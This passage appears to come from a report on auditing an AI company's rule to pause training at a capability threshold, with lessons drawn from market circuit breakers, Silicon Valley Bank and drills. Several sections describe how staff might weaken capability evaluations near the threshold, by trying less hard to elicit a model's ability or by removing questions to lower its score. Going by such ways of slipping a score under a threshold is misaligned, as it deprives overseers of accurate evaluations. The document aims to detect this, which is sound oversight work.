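The last 25 minutes are for the debrief. The auditor asks participants where they were unsure, reads out the times, and agrees with them on an owner and a deadline for each problem the exercise exposed. People will want to discuss whether the software fault was realistic, and the facilitator should keep that discussion short.

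Suppose the deputy reaches five of the seven directors in 40 minutes, and they vote four to one to stop training and reject the filter. The auditor can report that the contact list worked that day, the deputy knew what to do, and the directors could reach a decision from the information they had. The vote itself is weaker evidence, because stopping had no real consequences for the directors. A vote to continue, however, would have been a serious warning.

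### How far the usual remedies help

Participants behave differently when they know an emergency is invented, and they often know long in advance. Organizers of Cygnus gave planners the draft scenario nine months ahead. Some bodies wrote plans in the months before the exercise, which left them better prepared but made the exercise a poor test of their normal readiness. The usual remedy is to hold the exercise without notice. An AI company could announce a three-month window and let the auditor choose the day, which would show fairly well whether people can be reached.

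Surprise doesn't help much once the call begins, because the caller has to say that it is an exercise. The UK Resilience Academy recommends a prominent warning on most messages so that nobody outside the exercise mistakes them for a real emergency. A company could make the test more realistic by leaving the warning off and letting the board believe for an hour that a model had crossed the threshold. But directors who had been fooled once might hesitate over a real alarm, which would weaken the control the auditor was testing.

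Giving a halt real consequences is harder. The company can stop a real training run for an hour during the exercise, which would show that the stop command works on the full system and that somebody is willing to lose computing time. But a three-month pause lasts about 2,000 times as long, and no drill can reproduce the loss of a major customer or of a lead over a competitor. Using the company's real launch dates and revenue forecasts makes the discussion less abstract and can bring out objections that people would otherwise keep to themselves, though directors still know that the launch will go ahead whatever they decide in the exercise.

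A poorly chosen scenario can hide a fault as effectively as a bad test. Hallett recommends that a red team of outside experts challenge the planners' assumptions and ask "what if" questions. The academy describes a related method, the stress test, in which some players represent the threat and respond to each decision with a new problem. For the pause rule, outsiders might write six scenarios and pick one at random on the day of the exercise. At least two should describe events that the rule's trigger does not cover, such as a customer discovering a dangerous ability after training has ended.

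Outsiders also miss things, and a good scenario is wasted if nobody acts on the results. Exercise Alice, for example, featured a coronavirus and raised the question of quarantine four years before Britain had to decide on it.

To make sure lessons are acted on, Hallett recommends that governments publish a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six, and hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. Publication would have helped after Cygnus because councils and care homes had strong reasons to ask what was happening. A company may need to keep some findings about its models secret, but it can still tell its whole board how many actions are open and for how long.

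Deadlines and progress tables are not enough by themselves. The government had both, but preparations for leaving the European Union still drew officials away from pandemic planning. An urgent product launch could likewise draw staff away from fixing the pause rule. The best remedy is to repeat the test that found the fault. If the deputy couldn't reach the board in March, the auditor should ask the deputy to ring the directors again in June, and keep the finding open until enough of them answer.

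## The stock market trading halts of 1997 and 2020

US stock exchanges have a market-wide circuit breaker, which halts trading in all shares when an index falls by a set percentage in one day. The halt gives buyers and sellers time to assess the situation. Computers signal every exchange to stop, so no board has to vote. Exchanges adopted the breaker in 1988, and it halted trading on only one day before 2020, according to *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1*, an article by the exchange IEX. In March 2020 it halted trading four times in ten days. Exchanges also test it with simulated triggers, so outsiders can compare the tests with the real halts.

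The present levels date from 2012 and are based on the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, made them permanent in its order *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022).

| Fall from the previous day's close | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
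| 7 percent (Level 1) | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13 percent (Level 2) | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20 percent (Level 3) | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day.

### A trigger that went out of date

The exchanges created the breaker after October 19, 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 companies, fell almost 23 percent. Trading systems had broken down and some markets had shut without coordinating, so planned halts seemed better than accidental ones. Under the 1988 rules, a 250-point fall in the Dow, then equal to 12 percent, stopped trading for an hour, and a 400-point fall, then equal to 19 percent, stopped it for two.

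But the trigger levels stayed at the same number of points as share prices rose. A government working group had expected quarterly reviews of the levels, yet by November 1996 a fall of just 4.1 percent would have halted trading. That month, the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers* reported that the SEC wanted higher triggers and that neither halt had ever occurred. Early in 1997, the exchanges raised the levels to 350 and 550 points.

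On October 27, 1997, the Dow had fallen 350 points by 2:36 p.m., which triggered a 30-minute trading halt. The fall was 4.54 percent, and the Dow had fallen by at least that percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945. The trigger had originally equaled a 12 percent fall, which would have been about 926 points that day. Trading resumed at 3:06, and by 3:30 the Dow had fallen through the second trigger, which closed the market half an hour early. SEC staff interviewed the most active firms for *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998). All the firms thought the first trigger was too low, and most had waited out the halt.

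The circuit breaker operated as written, and the first reopening was orderly, but the breaker was poorly designed. Simple arithmetic was enough to find the fault while the breaker was dormant, and the SEC did find it, but the exchanges corrected only part of it. The threshold in the pause rule could go out of date in a similar way. If the questions in a weapons test leak into a model's training data, a score of 70 percent no longer means what it did when the company chose it. An auditor should ask when anyone last checked whether the threshold was still valid.

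In April 1998, the exchanges switched to percentages and set the levels at 10, 20 and 30. These were too high to be triggered by the "Flash Crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow dropped about 9 percent and rebounded within minutes. Even a 10 percent fall would not have halted trading, because the lowest level stopped applying at 2:30 p.m. and the crash began two minutes later. The exchanges lowered the levels in 2012. Both times, the exchanges corrected the trigger in response to the latest event, and most companies would probably do the same with a capability threshold.

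### March 2020

The exchanges and the industry's self-regulator studied the four halts with advisers from firms such as BlackRock and Citadel Securities, and published their findings in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Date | Start of the halt | Largest fall during the day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.01 percent | 7.6 percent |
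| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.58 percent | 9.5 percent |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.18 percent | 12 percent |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.83 percent | 5.2 percent |

Data processors that combine prices from all the exchanges check the index every second and send a message when it falls past a halt level. Each exchange then halts trading in the shares listed on it. On all four days, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) also opened a conference call with other markets and regulators before the index had fallen 7 percent, and kept it open until every share was trading again.

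All of the more than 9,000 shares stopped trading on time. Exchanges also halted about 900,000 series of options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price, but some 5,000 options trades still went through after the halts and the exchanges had to cancel them. Nasdaq's options markets accounted for about 4,800 of these and later changed their systems to remove the delay. CME, the Chicago exchange that trades futures on the index, had no automatic link, so its staff waited for the announcement on the conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute after each trigger. Roughly 4,400 contracts traded in those gaps, and CME let the trades stand.

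Reopening went well. Every company in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and according to the SEC, all other shares were trading within 30 minutes. The reopening auctions were somewhat smaller than normal opening auctions, but the two together were about as large as opening auctions had been in January. The last reopening was the quickest. The working group attributed this partly to practice, since firms had at first been unsure about the exchanges' differing rules on entering and canceling orders, and partly to all shares having already been trading that day.

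The working group also concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release from the World Federation of Exchanges, reports a similar conclusion, but the federation represents the exchanges that run these controls. The SEC agreed that the halts did no apparent harm but found the evidence of calming inconclusive. Three of the halts began within six minutes of the opening bell, which left little earlier trading to compare with what followed. Prices also normally swing most at the opening and settle during the morning, with or without a halt. The SEC's reading seems right. March 2020 is very good evidence that the breaker stops and restarts trading, but weak evidence that this achieves its purpose.

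### What the Saturday tests cover

On Saturday, April 11, 2026, from 8:30 a.m. to noon, the data processors sent simulated Level 1 and Level 2 halts. NYSE's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026) explains that its exchanges would take part from their main data site. Participating firms had to receive the halt message, the resume message and the related market data, then send orders as they normally would after a halt.

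OPRA (2025), which distributes options prices, announced four such Saturdays for 2026, including one in September that also covered Level 3. Under the rules the SEC approved in 2022, NYSE must join every industry-wide test, and firms it has designated under a regulation on the reliability of market systems must join at least one a year. Other firms may volunteer. MIAX, another exchange, likewise told certain members that they had to take part (*2026 Market Wide Circuit Breaker Testing on Saturday, April 11, 2026*, 2026). NYSE first imposed this duty on firms in 2018, and after the 2020 halts the working group recommended that all exchanges adopt it.

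After a test, each designated firm attests that it can do the four things "or have attempted to", so a firm that tried and failed could still truthfully sign. The 2022 rules partly make up for this. A firm that can't process a message should tell the exchange which message and, if it knows, why, and the exchange must keep the records. An auditor would learn more from the records of those failures than from the number of signatures.

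The rules also require the exchanges to report to the SEC within six months of any halt. The exchanges must review the breaker after a market fall of more than 5 percent, which comes close to triggering it, or after an exchange changes how it reopens. The steepest recent falls were smaller than 5 percent at the close. The S&P 500 closed down 4.36 percent on November 5, 2026, its largest fall since April 2025, according to the Japanese news report *米国株が急落、S&P500は4.36％安 下落率は2025年4月以来の大きさ* (日本時事新聞, 2026). It lost another 3.7 percent on November 20, according to *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year* (Associated Press, 2026). An AI company could likewise require a review whenever a model scores within five points of its pause threshold. The pause rule would then leave some records even in a year when no model crossed the threshold.

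In June 2019, the exchanges held their first test of how to reopen on the morning after a Level 3 halt. Preparing for the test exposed two problems. The exchanges planned to open in different ways, and one of the data processors would have rejected the official closing prices on the day of the halt, because it refused trade messages from the listing exchanges while trading was stopped. The exchanges corrected both problems in March 2020, the month the index came within a percentage point of Level 2, and successfully tested the new opening procedures that September.

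A simulated trigger can only test the steps that come after it enters the system. Checking that a firm processes a simulated halt message correctly doesn't test whether the index used to trigger a real halt is correct. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found a weakness in the index calculation by reviewing its design. The company that calculates the S&P 500 used three data centers but had no fully independent backup, which it said it intended to set up.

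### Whether traders sell to beat the halt

China's circuit breaker took effect on January 1, 2016, and lasted a week. A 5 percent fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. The index fell through both levels on January 4, the first trading day of the year. It did so again on January 7, when the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

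Many people blamed what economists call a magnet effect. Suppose the index is down 6 percent and a fund plans to sell some shares tomorrow. If trading might stop at 7 percent, the fund has a reason to sell now. Its sales push the index closer to 7 percent, which gives other funds the same reason, while possible buyers wait to see what happens. The control then speeds up the fall it was supposed to interrupt. In China, the second level was only two percentage points below the first, so traders who came back from the 15-minute halt knew they might have only a few minutes to sell. However, they had other reasons to sell that week, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders.

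The American evidence from 1997 is mixed on whether the first halt's trigger pulled prices toward it. The Dow came within seven points of the trigger at 1:59 p.m. and then recovered about 70 points, which counts against such an effect. There was also no rush of trading just before the halt. But some buyers did pull back, and a few firms saw institutions selling faster.

There is more reason to suspect that the second halt's trigger hastened the fall in prices. After the first halt ended, S&P 500 shares fell by 0.10 percent a minute, ten times as fast as in the morning. The average gap between buying and selling prices was 47 percent wider than four days earlier. Nearly all the firms that SEC staff interviewed said the second trigger strongly pulled prices toward it. But the fall did not steadily accelerate as prices neared the trigger, and it slowed slightly at the end. The staff concluded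 that one event was not enough to determine whether triggers have this effect.

In 2016, an SEC advisory subcommittee cited China when it suggested raising the American Level 1 threshold from 7 to 10 percent. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group rejected this after the 2020 halts. It pointed out that the index fell 6.07 percent on March 11 without reaching 7, and 12.18 percent on March 16 without reaching 13, which is reasonable evidence against a magnet effect. The group also argued that prices kept falling after each halt, which suggested they were not tied to the 7 percent level. This argument is weaker, because traders could have rushed to sell before the halt and still wanted to sell more afterward. They also had almost no time to rush on three of the four days, because the index reached 7 percent within minutes of the opening.

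The cases are easier to reconcile if we separate short halts from early closures. China's second level and the second trigger in 1997 both closed the market until the next day, so traders who hesitated had to wait overnight to trade. The current US Level 1 halt lasts only 15 minutes. A magnet effect could therefore be real near a threshold that closes the market but negligible near one that briefly interrupts trading. If so, a magnet effect in the United States is most likely near the 20 percent threshold, where the working group had no data and drew no conclusion.

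Testing the signal could not have revealed any of this. China's exchanges could have sent simulated halts through their systems every weekend in 2015, and every message might have arrived on time, but traders would have had no reason to sell early because no money was at stake. Even the first real halt may not show how people will behave once they have learned the rule. In 1997, several firms that traded with mathematical models told the SEC's staff that they had not built the breaker into those models and could not do so in an afternoon, but they had plenty of time to do so afterward.

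People at an AI company might also change their behavior as a model approaches the threshold. Engineers who expect a long pause could hurry to finish a training run before the next evaluation. The evaluation team could, without quite meaning to, try less hard to draw out the model's full ability. An auditor can look for both in ordinary records. For example, if the team spent 40 hours improving its prompts for a model that scored 50 percent but 10 hours for one that scored 68 percent, the auditor should ask why. The auditor should also ask about any sudden increase in computing power just before a scheduled evaluation.

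### A false result for the pause rule

Suppose the internal auditor wants to know what happens in the hours after a score crosses a threshold. The board's chair and one senior engineer agree to the test, and nobody else knows. The auditor enters a score of 74 percent for a saved copy of the model in training, where the threshold is 70. The record looks ordinary to staff, but a hidden mark lets the company's software keep the score out of real safety reports. When the order to stop training arrives, the senior engineer has the engineer on duty stop a small job instead.

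The timings below are invented. As in the tabletop exercise, the risk officer can order a temporary halt before the board meets.

| Step | Time | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor enters the false score | Tuesday, 10:00 a.m. | |
| Software alerts the evaluation lead | Tuesday, 10:02 a.m. | 2 minutes |
| The evaluation lead opens the alert | Tuesday, 2:30 p.m. | 4 hours 28 minutes |
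| The evaluation lead tells the risk officer | Wednesday, 9:10 a.m. | 18 hours 40 minutes |
| The risk officer orders a temporary halt | Wednesday, 9:40 a.m. | 30 minutes |
| The engineer stops the small job | Wednesday, 9:52 a.m. | 12 minutes |
| The risk officer tells the chair | Friday, 4:00 p.m. | 54 hours 8 minutes |

The company met both of the rule's time limits, yet a real training run would have continued for almost 24 hours. Buying a faster alert system would save two minutes. Most of the delay came after the evaluation lead read the score, so the auditor should ask about that period. The risk officer's order is better evidence than the same decision in a discussion exercise, because the officer believed it would stop the real run.

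The evaluation lead may well spend those 18 hours repeating the evaluation, and unless the repeat is also falsified, it will give the model's true score, perhaps 52 percent. The false result will then look like a glitch, and the test will end early. The test would still show whether the lead reports a high score before checking it, but it wouldn't show whether the later steps work.

A more laborious method still works when repeated. The auditor asks a specialist to train a separate copy of the model on the test's answers, so that it really scores above 70 percent without gaining the dangerous ability, then queues that copy for evaluation. This method also tests an earlier step, because the team has to run the test and read the result correctly. It does not show that the team would recognize a dangerous model that scores poorly on the test. Neither method tests the board, because the chair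 ends the exercise before the other directors hear of it.

### Announced tests, surprise tests and false alarms

OPRA published its 2026 test schedule in September 2025, seven months before the first test. Exchanges have good reason to give notice, because hundreds of firms must connect at once and a surprise halt on a weekday would cost investors money. Notice does no harm in a test of whether two computer systems can communicate. It matters much more for a step like CME's, where somebody has to hear an announcement and act, because that person will be ready on a Saturday that has been in the calendar for months.

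For the pause rule, the company could start with an announced test to find broken alerts and missing permissions, so that these faults don't disrupt a later unannounced test. It could then run the unannounced test during a period the board has approved.

Surprise tests should be rare, however. If real crossings happen once in five years and the company holds four surprise tests a year, about 20 of every 21 alarms will be false. Staff will notice, and an evaluation lead who assumes the latest alarm is another test may leave it until Monday. Even with one surprise test a year, five in six alarms would be false. The company can reduce the danger by making the first steps quick enough to take every time, such as a call to the risk officer that lasts a few minutes.

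People can also mistake a test for a real event. On January 13, 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency agency started an unannounced missile drill at a change of shift. The recorded message included both the word "exercise" and the phrase "this is not a drill". An employee who later said he believed the attack was real sent a warning to phones across the state. The agency had no correction ready and took 38 minutes to send one to the same phones.

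A false threshold crossing would frighten fewer people, but it could still do damage. The risk officer might warn a government agency, or an employee might tell a journalist, and if the company is listed, the rumor could move its share price. Before the test, the auditor should write the message that will end it and decide who will send it. The senior engineer should watch for warnings and stop the test at once if one is about to leave the company.

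The auditor also needs a plan in case a real score crosses the threshold during the test period. Staff should treat every alert as real until the auditor confirms in writing that the specific record behind it is false. A general message that "the alert was a test" could lead them to dismiss a second, genuine score that arrived the same afternoon.

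## Silicon Valley Bank's untested emergency borrowing plan

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and the venture capital firms that invest in them. On March 9, 2023, its customers tried to withdraw about $42 billion, and the bank turned to an emergency borrowing plan that it had never properly tested. California's banking regulator closed the bank the next morning. Nobody at the bank could have missed the emergency, so a simulated alarm would not have helped much. The bank's problem was getting cash, and a readiness test checks whether people could carry out a step like emergency borrowing today.

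### What the plan relied on

Banks take deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and put much of the money into loans and bonds that last for years. A contingency funding plan sets out how a bank would raise cash if many customers withdrew at once, by selling assets or borrowing against them.

Selling its bonds would have been ruinous for Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and invested much of the new money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. According to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the bonds it planned to hold to maturity had unrealized losses of $15.2 billion at the end of 2022. Its equity was only slightly larger, at $15.5 billion. Accounting rules let the bank keep these losses off its balance sheet while it held the bonds, but selling some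 of them would generally have forced it to recognize the losses on all of them.

The bank's remaining option was to borrow. *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure, describes faults in each of the main sources from which the bank might have borrowed.

| Source of cash | How it works | Its state in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
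| Repurchase agreements | The bank sells bonds and agrees to buy them back later, which amounts to a short loan | The bank had too few of these arrangements and had not signed up for the Federal Reserve's own standing facility |
| Federal Home Loan Banks | These lenders, which their member banks own, make loans against collateral | The bank could not quickly move bonds held there to the Federal Reserve |
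| The discount window | The Federal Reserve lends to banks against collateral | The bank had pledged little collateral and had made no test transactions |

In November 2021, 16 months before the run, examiners found that the bank's assumptions about how much it could borrow in an emergency were unrealistic and that it had done too little to test its funding sources. The bank had only partly fixed these faults when it failed. It did not test its ability to borrow at the discount window in 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review.

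The bank's internal auditors should have pushed it to test its emergency borrowing plan. The Federal Reserve OIG reports that they were slow and reactive in testing the bank's risk management. They found errors in its interest-rate models as early as December 2020 but lacked the standing to get them fixed.

### A failed test that everyone called "operational"

The bank also ran internal liquidity stress tests, which estimate how much cash customers would withdraw in a crisis and compare it with how much the bank could raise. From July 2022, federal rules required it to hold enough readily saleable assets to survive 30 days of stress in these tests. The bank repeatedly failed the tests. It was about $18 billion short over 30 days at the end of August, and about $23 billion short over 90 days at the end of September.

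The bank's managers and its supervisors called the 90-day shortfall "real" but the 30-day one "operational". They reasoned that the bank owned enough bonds to cover the first month and only lacked the means to turn them into cash quickly. The label understated the problem, because a bank that can't turn its bonds into cash quickly can't pay its customers. The Federal Reserve later concluded that the 30-day shortfall apparently broke the rule and that supervisors should have ordered the bank to raise more cash immediately.

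This trigger fired, and people explained it away. Nobody hid the failed test, so an auditor who searched for deleted scores or private messages would have found nothing wrong. The auditor would have needed to check what the rule required after a failed test and whether anyone had done it. By early 2023, the bank had activated its contingency funding plan, but only at the lowest level.

### Changing the model after a breach

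In October 2022, the bank changed its stress test's assumptions about how much borrowers might draw from existing credit lines and how much cash the bank would need during the working day. The first change cut its 30-day requirement by about $8 billion, and the second by about $5 billion. Together they would have erased about 70 percent of August's shortfall without the bank raising any cash.

It had done something similar in April with its interest-rate limits, which it had breached on and off since 2017. One of these limits applied to the economic value of equity, which is the present value of everything the bank expects to receive minus the present value of everything it expects to pay. A rise in interest rates reduces both values, but it reduces the value of long-dated payments more. If the bank assumes that customers will leave their deposits for longer, the value of the deposits falls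 more when rates rise, which offsets more of the loss on the bonds.

A hypothetical bank has $200 billion of assets that lose 4 percent of their value, or $8 billion, when rates rise by one percentage point. If the present value of its $180 billion of deposits falls by 1 percent, the bank gains back $1.8 billion, for a net loss of $6.2 billion. With the same bonds and customers, the bank could instead assume that customers will stay longer, so that the present value of the deposits falls by 3 percent. It would then gain back $5.4 billion, for a net loss of only $2.6 billion.

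Silicon Valley Bank based its change on a consultant's study and its own analysis. The Federal Reserve considered this support poor because many of the deposits were new and rising rates usually make customers leave sooner. The change brought the bank back within its limit, but it was soon over again. The board's risk committee had heard about the breaches, but there is no evidence that managers told the full board.

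Changing a model after a bad result can be an honest correction, and the Federal Reserve could not establish why managers made the October changes. It still objected to their timing and to the fact that every change made the results look better. An AI company would also be tempted to change its tests after a bad result, because declaring that an AI model has crossed a threshold brings burdensome duties.

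Suppose a model answers 148 of 200 questions correctly on a weapons test, or 74 percent, and the pause rule's threshold is 70 percent. The evaluation team then removes 40 questions as flawed. The model had answered 37 of them correctly, so its score falls to 111 out of 160, or 69 percent. If the flaws were unrelated to the model's answers, it should have answered only about 30 of the 40 correctly. The team may have chosen questions the model got right in order to bring the score below the threshold. But if the team removed the questions because their answers had leaked into the training data, the model would be expected to do well on them.

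To tell which, the auditor could mix the 40 questions with 40 others and ask a specialist who hasn't seen the model's answers to pick out the flawed ones. Until then, the company should treat the original score as valid and report both figures to the board. The auditor should also rescore earlier models on the shorter test. If the team has quietly made the test harder to fail, the change in those models' scores will show by how much.

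### March 8 to 10, 2023

The table gives the sequence of events as far as public accounts allow. The sums come mainly from the Federal Reserve OIG and the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. The cash balance on Thursday and the abandoned share sale come from *Silicon Valley Bank*, a less authoritative online account. The time of the closure comes from *A Closer Look at Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), a policy note from the Japanese banking group MUFG.

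| Time in California | What happened |
|---|---|
| Wednesday, March 8 | The bank's parent company announces that it has sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and plans to raise $2.25 billion by issuing shares. Silvergate, another Californian bank, announces that it will close. |
| Thursday, during the day | Customers ask to withdraw about $42 billion, a quarter of the bank's $166 billion in deposits. |
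| Thursday, close of business | The bank is about $1 billion overdrawn and can't make outgoing payments. |
| Thursday evening to Friday morning | The bank tells supervisors that it expects customers to withdraw more than $100 billion on Friday. |
| Early Friday | The bank abandons the share sale and looks for a buyer. |
| Friday, before 9 a.m. | California's regulator closes the bank and hands it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). |

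The attempts to move collateral are harder to reconstruct because the Federal Reserve's review gives no times or amounts for them. The *Preface* (2023) to the review explains that it did not examine events after March 8. In its brief account of the final days, supervisors focused on whether the bank could pledge more collateral to its Home Loan Bank or the discount window. The bank could not move its bonds to the discount window quickly enough, either from the Home Loan Bank or from the custody bank that held them for safekeeping.

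The bank also had little time, because the discount window generally lends until 7 p.m. Eastern time, which is 4 p.m. in California. If Thursday's withdrawals came evenly over a ten-hour day, the bank needed another $4.2 billion for each hour a transfer took. By comparison, Washington Mutual's customers withdrew about $19 billion over 16 days before it failed in 2008. Silicon Valley Bank's stress test had assumed a pace closer to that. Examiners complained in 2021 that the test's main scenario unfolded gradually, and in early 2023 they found too little support for the bank's assumption that many customers would wait at least a month before leaving.

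### How much a tested plan would have helped

The Federal Reserve judged that better preparation probably would not have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly. A rough calculation supports the first point. At the end of 2022, the bonds the bank planned to hold to maturity had a book value of about $91 billion and a market value of about $76 billion. Pledging all of them on Thursday would not have covered the $142 billion that customers withdrew or were trying to withdraw by Friday. The bank could also have pledged loans, but lenders normally advance less than the full value of collateral.

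*Lender of Last Resort* (2025) describes the bank as solvent and rich in collateral, and attributes its failure to get a large enough loan to operational limits and regulators' decisions. It has a point about the lender's role, and the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group, likewise recommends improving emergency lending itself as well as banks' preparations for it. But the bank was barely solvent if its bonds were valued at market prices, which is how a buyer would have valued them. Kelly and Rose (2025), in *Rushing to Judgment and the Banking Crisis of 2023*, trace the crisis to banks' business models, which practice at borrowing would not have changed.

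The amount the bank needed also depended on what customers believed. If it had paid everyone promptly on Thursday, some customers waiting to withdraw on Friday might have stayed, so a tested plan might have worked. The discount window could lend a great deal at short notice. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, discount window loans rose from $4.6 billion on March 9 to $152.9 billion on March 15, although the Federal Reserve had eased the lending terms by then.

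### How a readiness test works

*How to Test Your Contingency Funding Plan* (2026), a guide from RiskTemplate, which sells compliance templates, recommends combining readiness tests with stress tests and tabletop exercises. Silicon Valley Bank ran stress tests, but they did not lead it to carry out the practical checks it needed.

The tester first calls every contact in the plan, including the lender. The people who would request the loan then log in to the lender's system from their own computers. The tester compares the lender's list of authorized borrowers with the bank's current staff, because someone the bank has authorized to borrow may be missing from the lender's list. The tester then checks that the collateral is in place and that the lender has confirmed its value. Finally, the bank borrows a small sum and repays it the next day.

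The loan is the best part of the test because it can expose problems that nobody thought to list, such as an extra form for first-time borrowers. It is also cheap, since borrowing $1 million overnight at 4 percent annual interest costs about $110.

However, a bank that can borrow $1 million may not be able to move $20 billion of bonds by 4 p.m. To find out, it should time at least one large transfer of collateral between institutions, which doesn't require a large loan.

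*Replacing the Glass* (Gibson, 2026), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, explains that banks can now request most discount window loans through an online portal but must still telephone for secondary credit, which is for banks too weak to qualify for the ordinary kind. A healthy bank that tests only the portal is therefore practicing a method it may not be able to use in a crisis. Similarly, a halt under the pause rule that works on a weekday afternoon might depend on an engineer who isn't on duty at night.

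Readiness also declines over time, especially in a company that is growing quickly. One director of Silicon Valley Bank's parent company told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth. An AI company can limit the lag by repeating its readiness tests at fixed intervals and whenever it moves to new machines, changes cloud provider or replaces someone on the contact list.

### What US regulators have said about test borrowing

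In July 2023, US regulators issued guidance on contingency funding plans, which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency published as Bulletin 2023-25. RiskTemplate summarizes it as requiring banks to review and revise their plans periodically. The guidance also advises banks to consider small, regular transactions at the discount window so that staff know how it works, but it does not require every bank to make a test loan.

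The Federal Reserve has since made borrowing easier. Gibson admits that the basic process of telephoning for a loan had hardly changed since the 1970s. The Fed asked for comments on that process in 2024. Saphir (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Fed's discount window supports market liquidity, Jefferson says*, that the Fed's portal handled 60 percent of discount window loans by September 2026.

But regulators no longer agree on how much banks should prepare to use the discount window in particular. In January, *Fed fractures post-SVB consensus on emergency liquidity* (Kirkel and Xiao, 2026) reported that new supervisory principles supported funding from Home Loan Banks over discount window preparedness. By the autumn, regulators were moving the other way. *Imminent US shake-up of LCR slated to include discount window* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that a coming change to liquidity rules would take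 account of the window. The FDIC's chair, Travis Hill, had raised the idea of counting banks' capacity to borrow there in June, according to *FDIC floats counting discount window borrowing toward liquidity* (Ni, 2026).

Counting unused borrowing capacity toward regulatory requirements would give banks a reason to pledge collateral in advance. *Former Richmond Fed chief to oppose discount window reform* (Koroes, 2026) reported in October that Jeffrey Lacker, a former head of the Richmond Fed, thinks this would be "unwise". The danger in giving a bank credit for a dormant control is that a bank as badly prepared as Silicon Valley Bank could count money it would be unable to get in time. Regulators could reduce this danger by counting only what a bank can borrow against collateral it has already pledged, and only if it has recently taken out a test loan.

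### A readiness checklist for the pause rule

To stop a training run, an AI company needs people, permissions and arrangements rather than borrowed cash, and these are easy to neglect until they are needed. The auditor could use the checklist below.

| Question | Test | A result that should worry the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the run at night? | Ring the contact list at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and time how long it takes to reach someone with written authority | Only the risk officer has authority, and the phone is off |
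| Does their access work? | Have that person log in and stop a small job on the machines that run the real training | The account lost its permissions when the company moved to new machines |
| Will outside suppliers act? | Ask the cloud provider's emergency line to suspend a few machines | The provider takes such orders only from a manager who has left |
| Can engineers restore a saved state? | Restart training from a recent copy on spare machines | The copy contains the model but not everything needed to resume |
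| What would a halt cost? | Have the finance team estimate the cost per day and show it to the board | The estimate leaves out penalties for late delivery |
| Which contracts would it breach? | Have lawyers list every promised delivery date and computing commitment | A major customer can cancel after ten days' delay |

The restoration test needs the most care. To resume training properly, engineers need the model's weights, its place in the training data and the optimizer state, which is a record of recent adjustments that helps determine the next ones. The auditor can ask them to restore a copy from last week, train it for an hour and compare the results with the original run's records for the same hour. Small differences are normal, but a sudden jump in the error rate suggests something is missing.

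The company can estimate the cost of a pause with simple arithmetic. If a training run uses 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, leaving them idle costs $960,000 a day, or about $86 million over 90 days. The cost would be lower if the company could use the chips for other work. The directors should see these figures before an emergency, because otherwise they will first hear them from the people who most want training to continue.

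Like a bank's pledged collateral, contract terms that allow a pause have to be arranged before the emergency. The company could add a clause to new contracts that allows delays for safety reasons. Customers may want a discount in return, just as a bank that pledges bonds to one lender gives up the chance to use them elsewhere. Staying ready costs money every year, even when nothing happens, so a company that has budgeted nothing for it probably isn't ready.

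### Being able to stop and choosing to stop

A company could pass every item on the checklist and still keep training a dangerous model. Silicon Valley Bank had time to decide while it could still act. Its stress tests showed a shortfall from July 2022, when it could have raised money calmly, and in November managers told the board that the bank needed to take more significant steps. But the board's papers for January and February 2023 show no growing interest in the restructuring that the bank attempted in March. Better access to the discount window would not have made the directors act sooner, and might have made them feel safer about waiting.

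Being ready to stop can still influence the decision by removing reasons to delay. An engineer who has never restored a training run can honestly argue that stopping might destroy weeks of work. After a successful restoration test, the chief executive can't use that argument, and the company has to discuss whether the model is dangerous and whether it will accept the consequences of stopping.

Banks that are able to borrow from the discount window may still hesitate because customers and investors could take the loan as a sign of trouble. Hill acknowledged in June 2026 that regulators had not solved this "stigma problem", despite improvements to the window. An AI company that halts a training run also signals to its customers and competitors that something may be wrong. If it regularly stops runs for tests, outsiders will learn less from any one stop, but a three-month pause would be hard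 to explain as a test.

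## Deepwater Horizon's emergency shut-off and the arithmetic of testing

The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had an automatic system for sealing its well in a disaster, but a supervisor later said that nobody had tested it in eight years. On April 20, 2010, oil and gas surged up BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the rig. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. Investigators raised the equipment from the seabed and found latent faults in both control units. The chance that such faults will defeat a standby system depends heavily on how often people test it and how much of it each test covers. We can calculate the effect of both with simple arithmetic.

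### A shut-off with two control units

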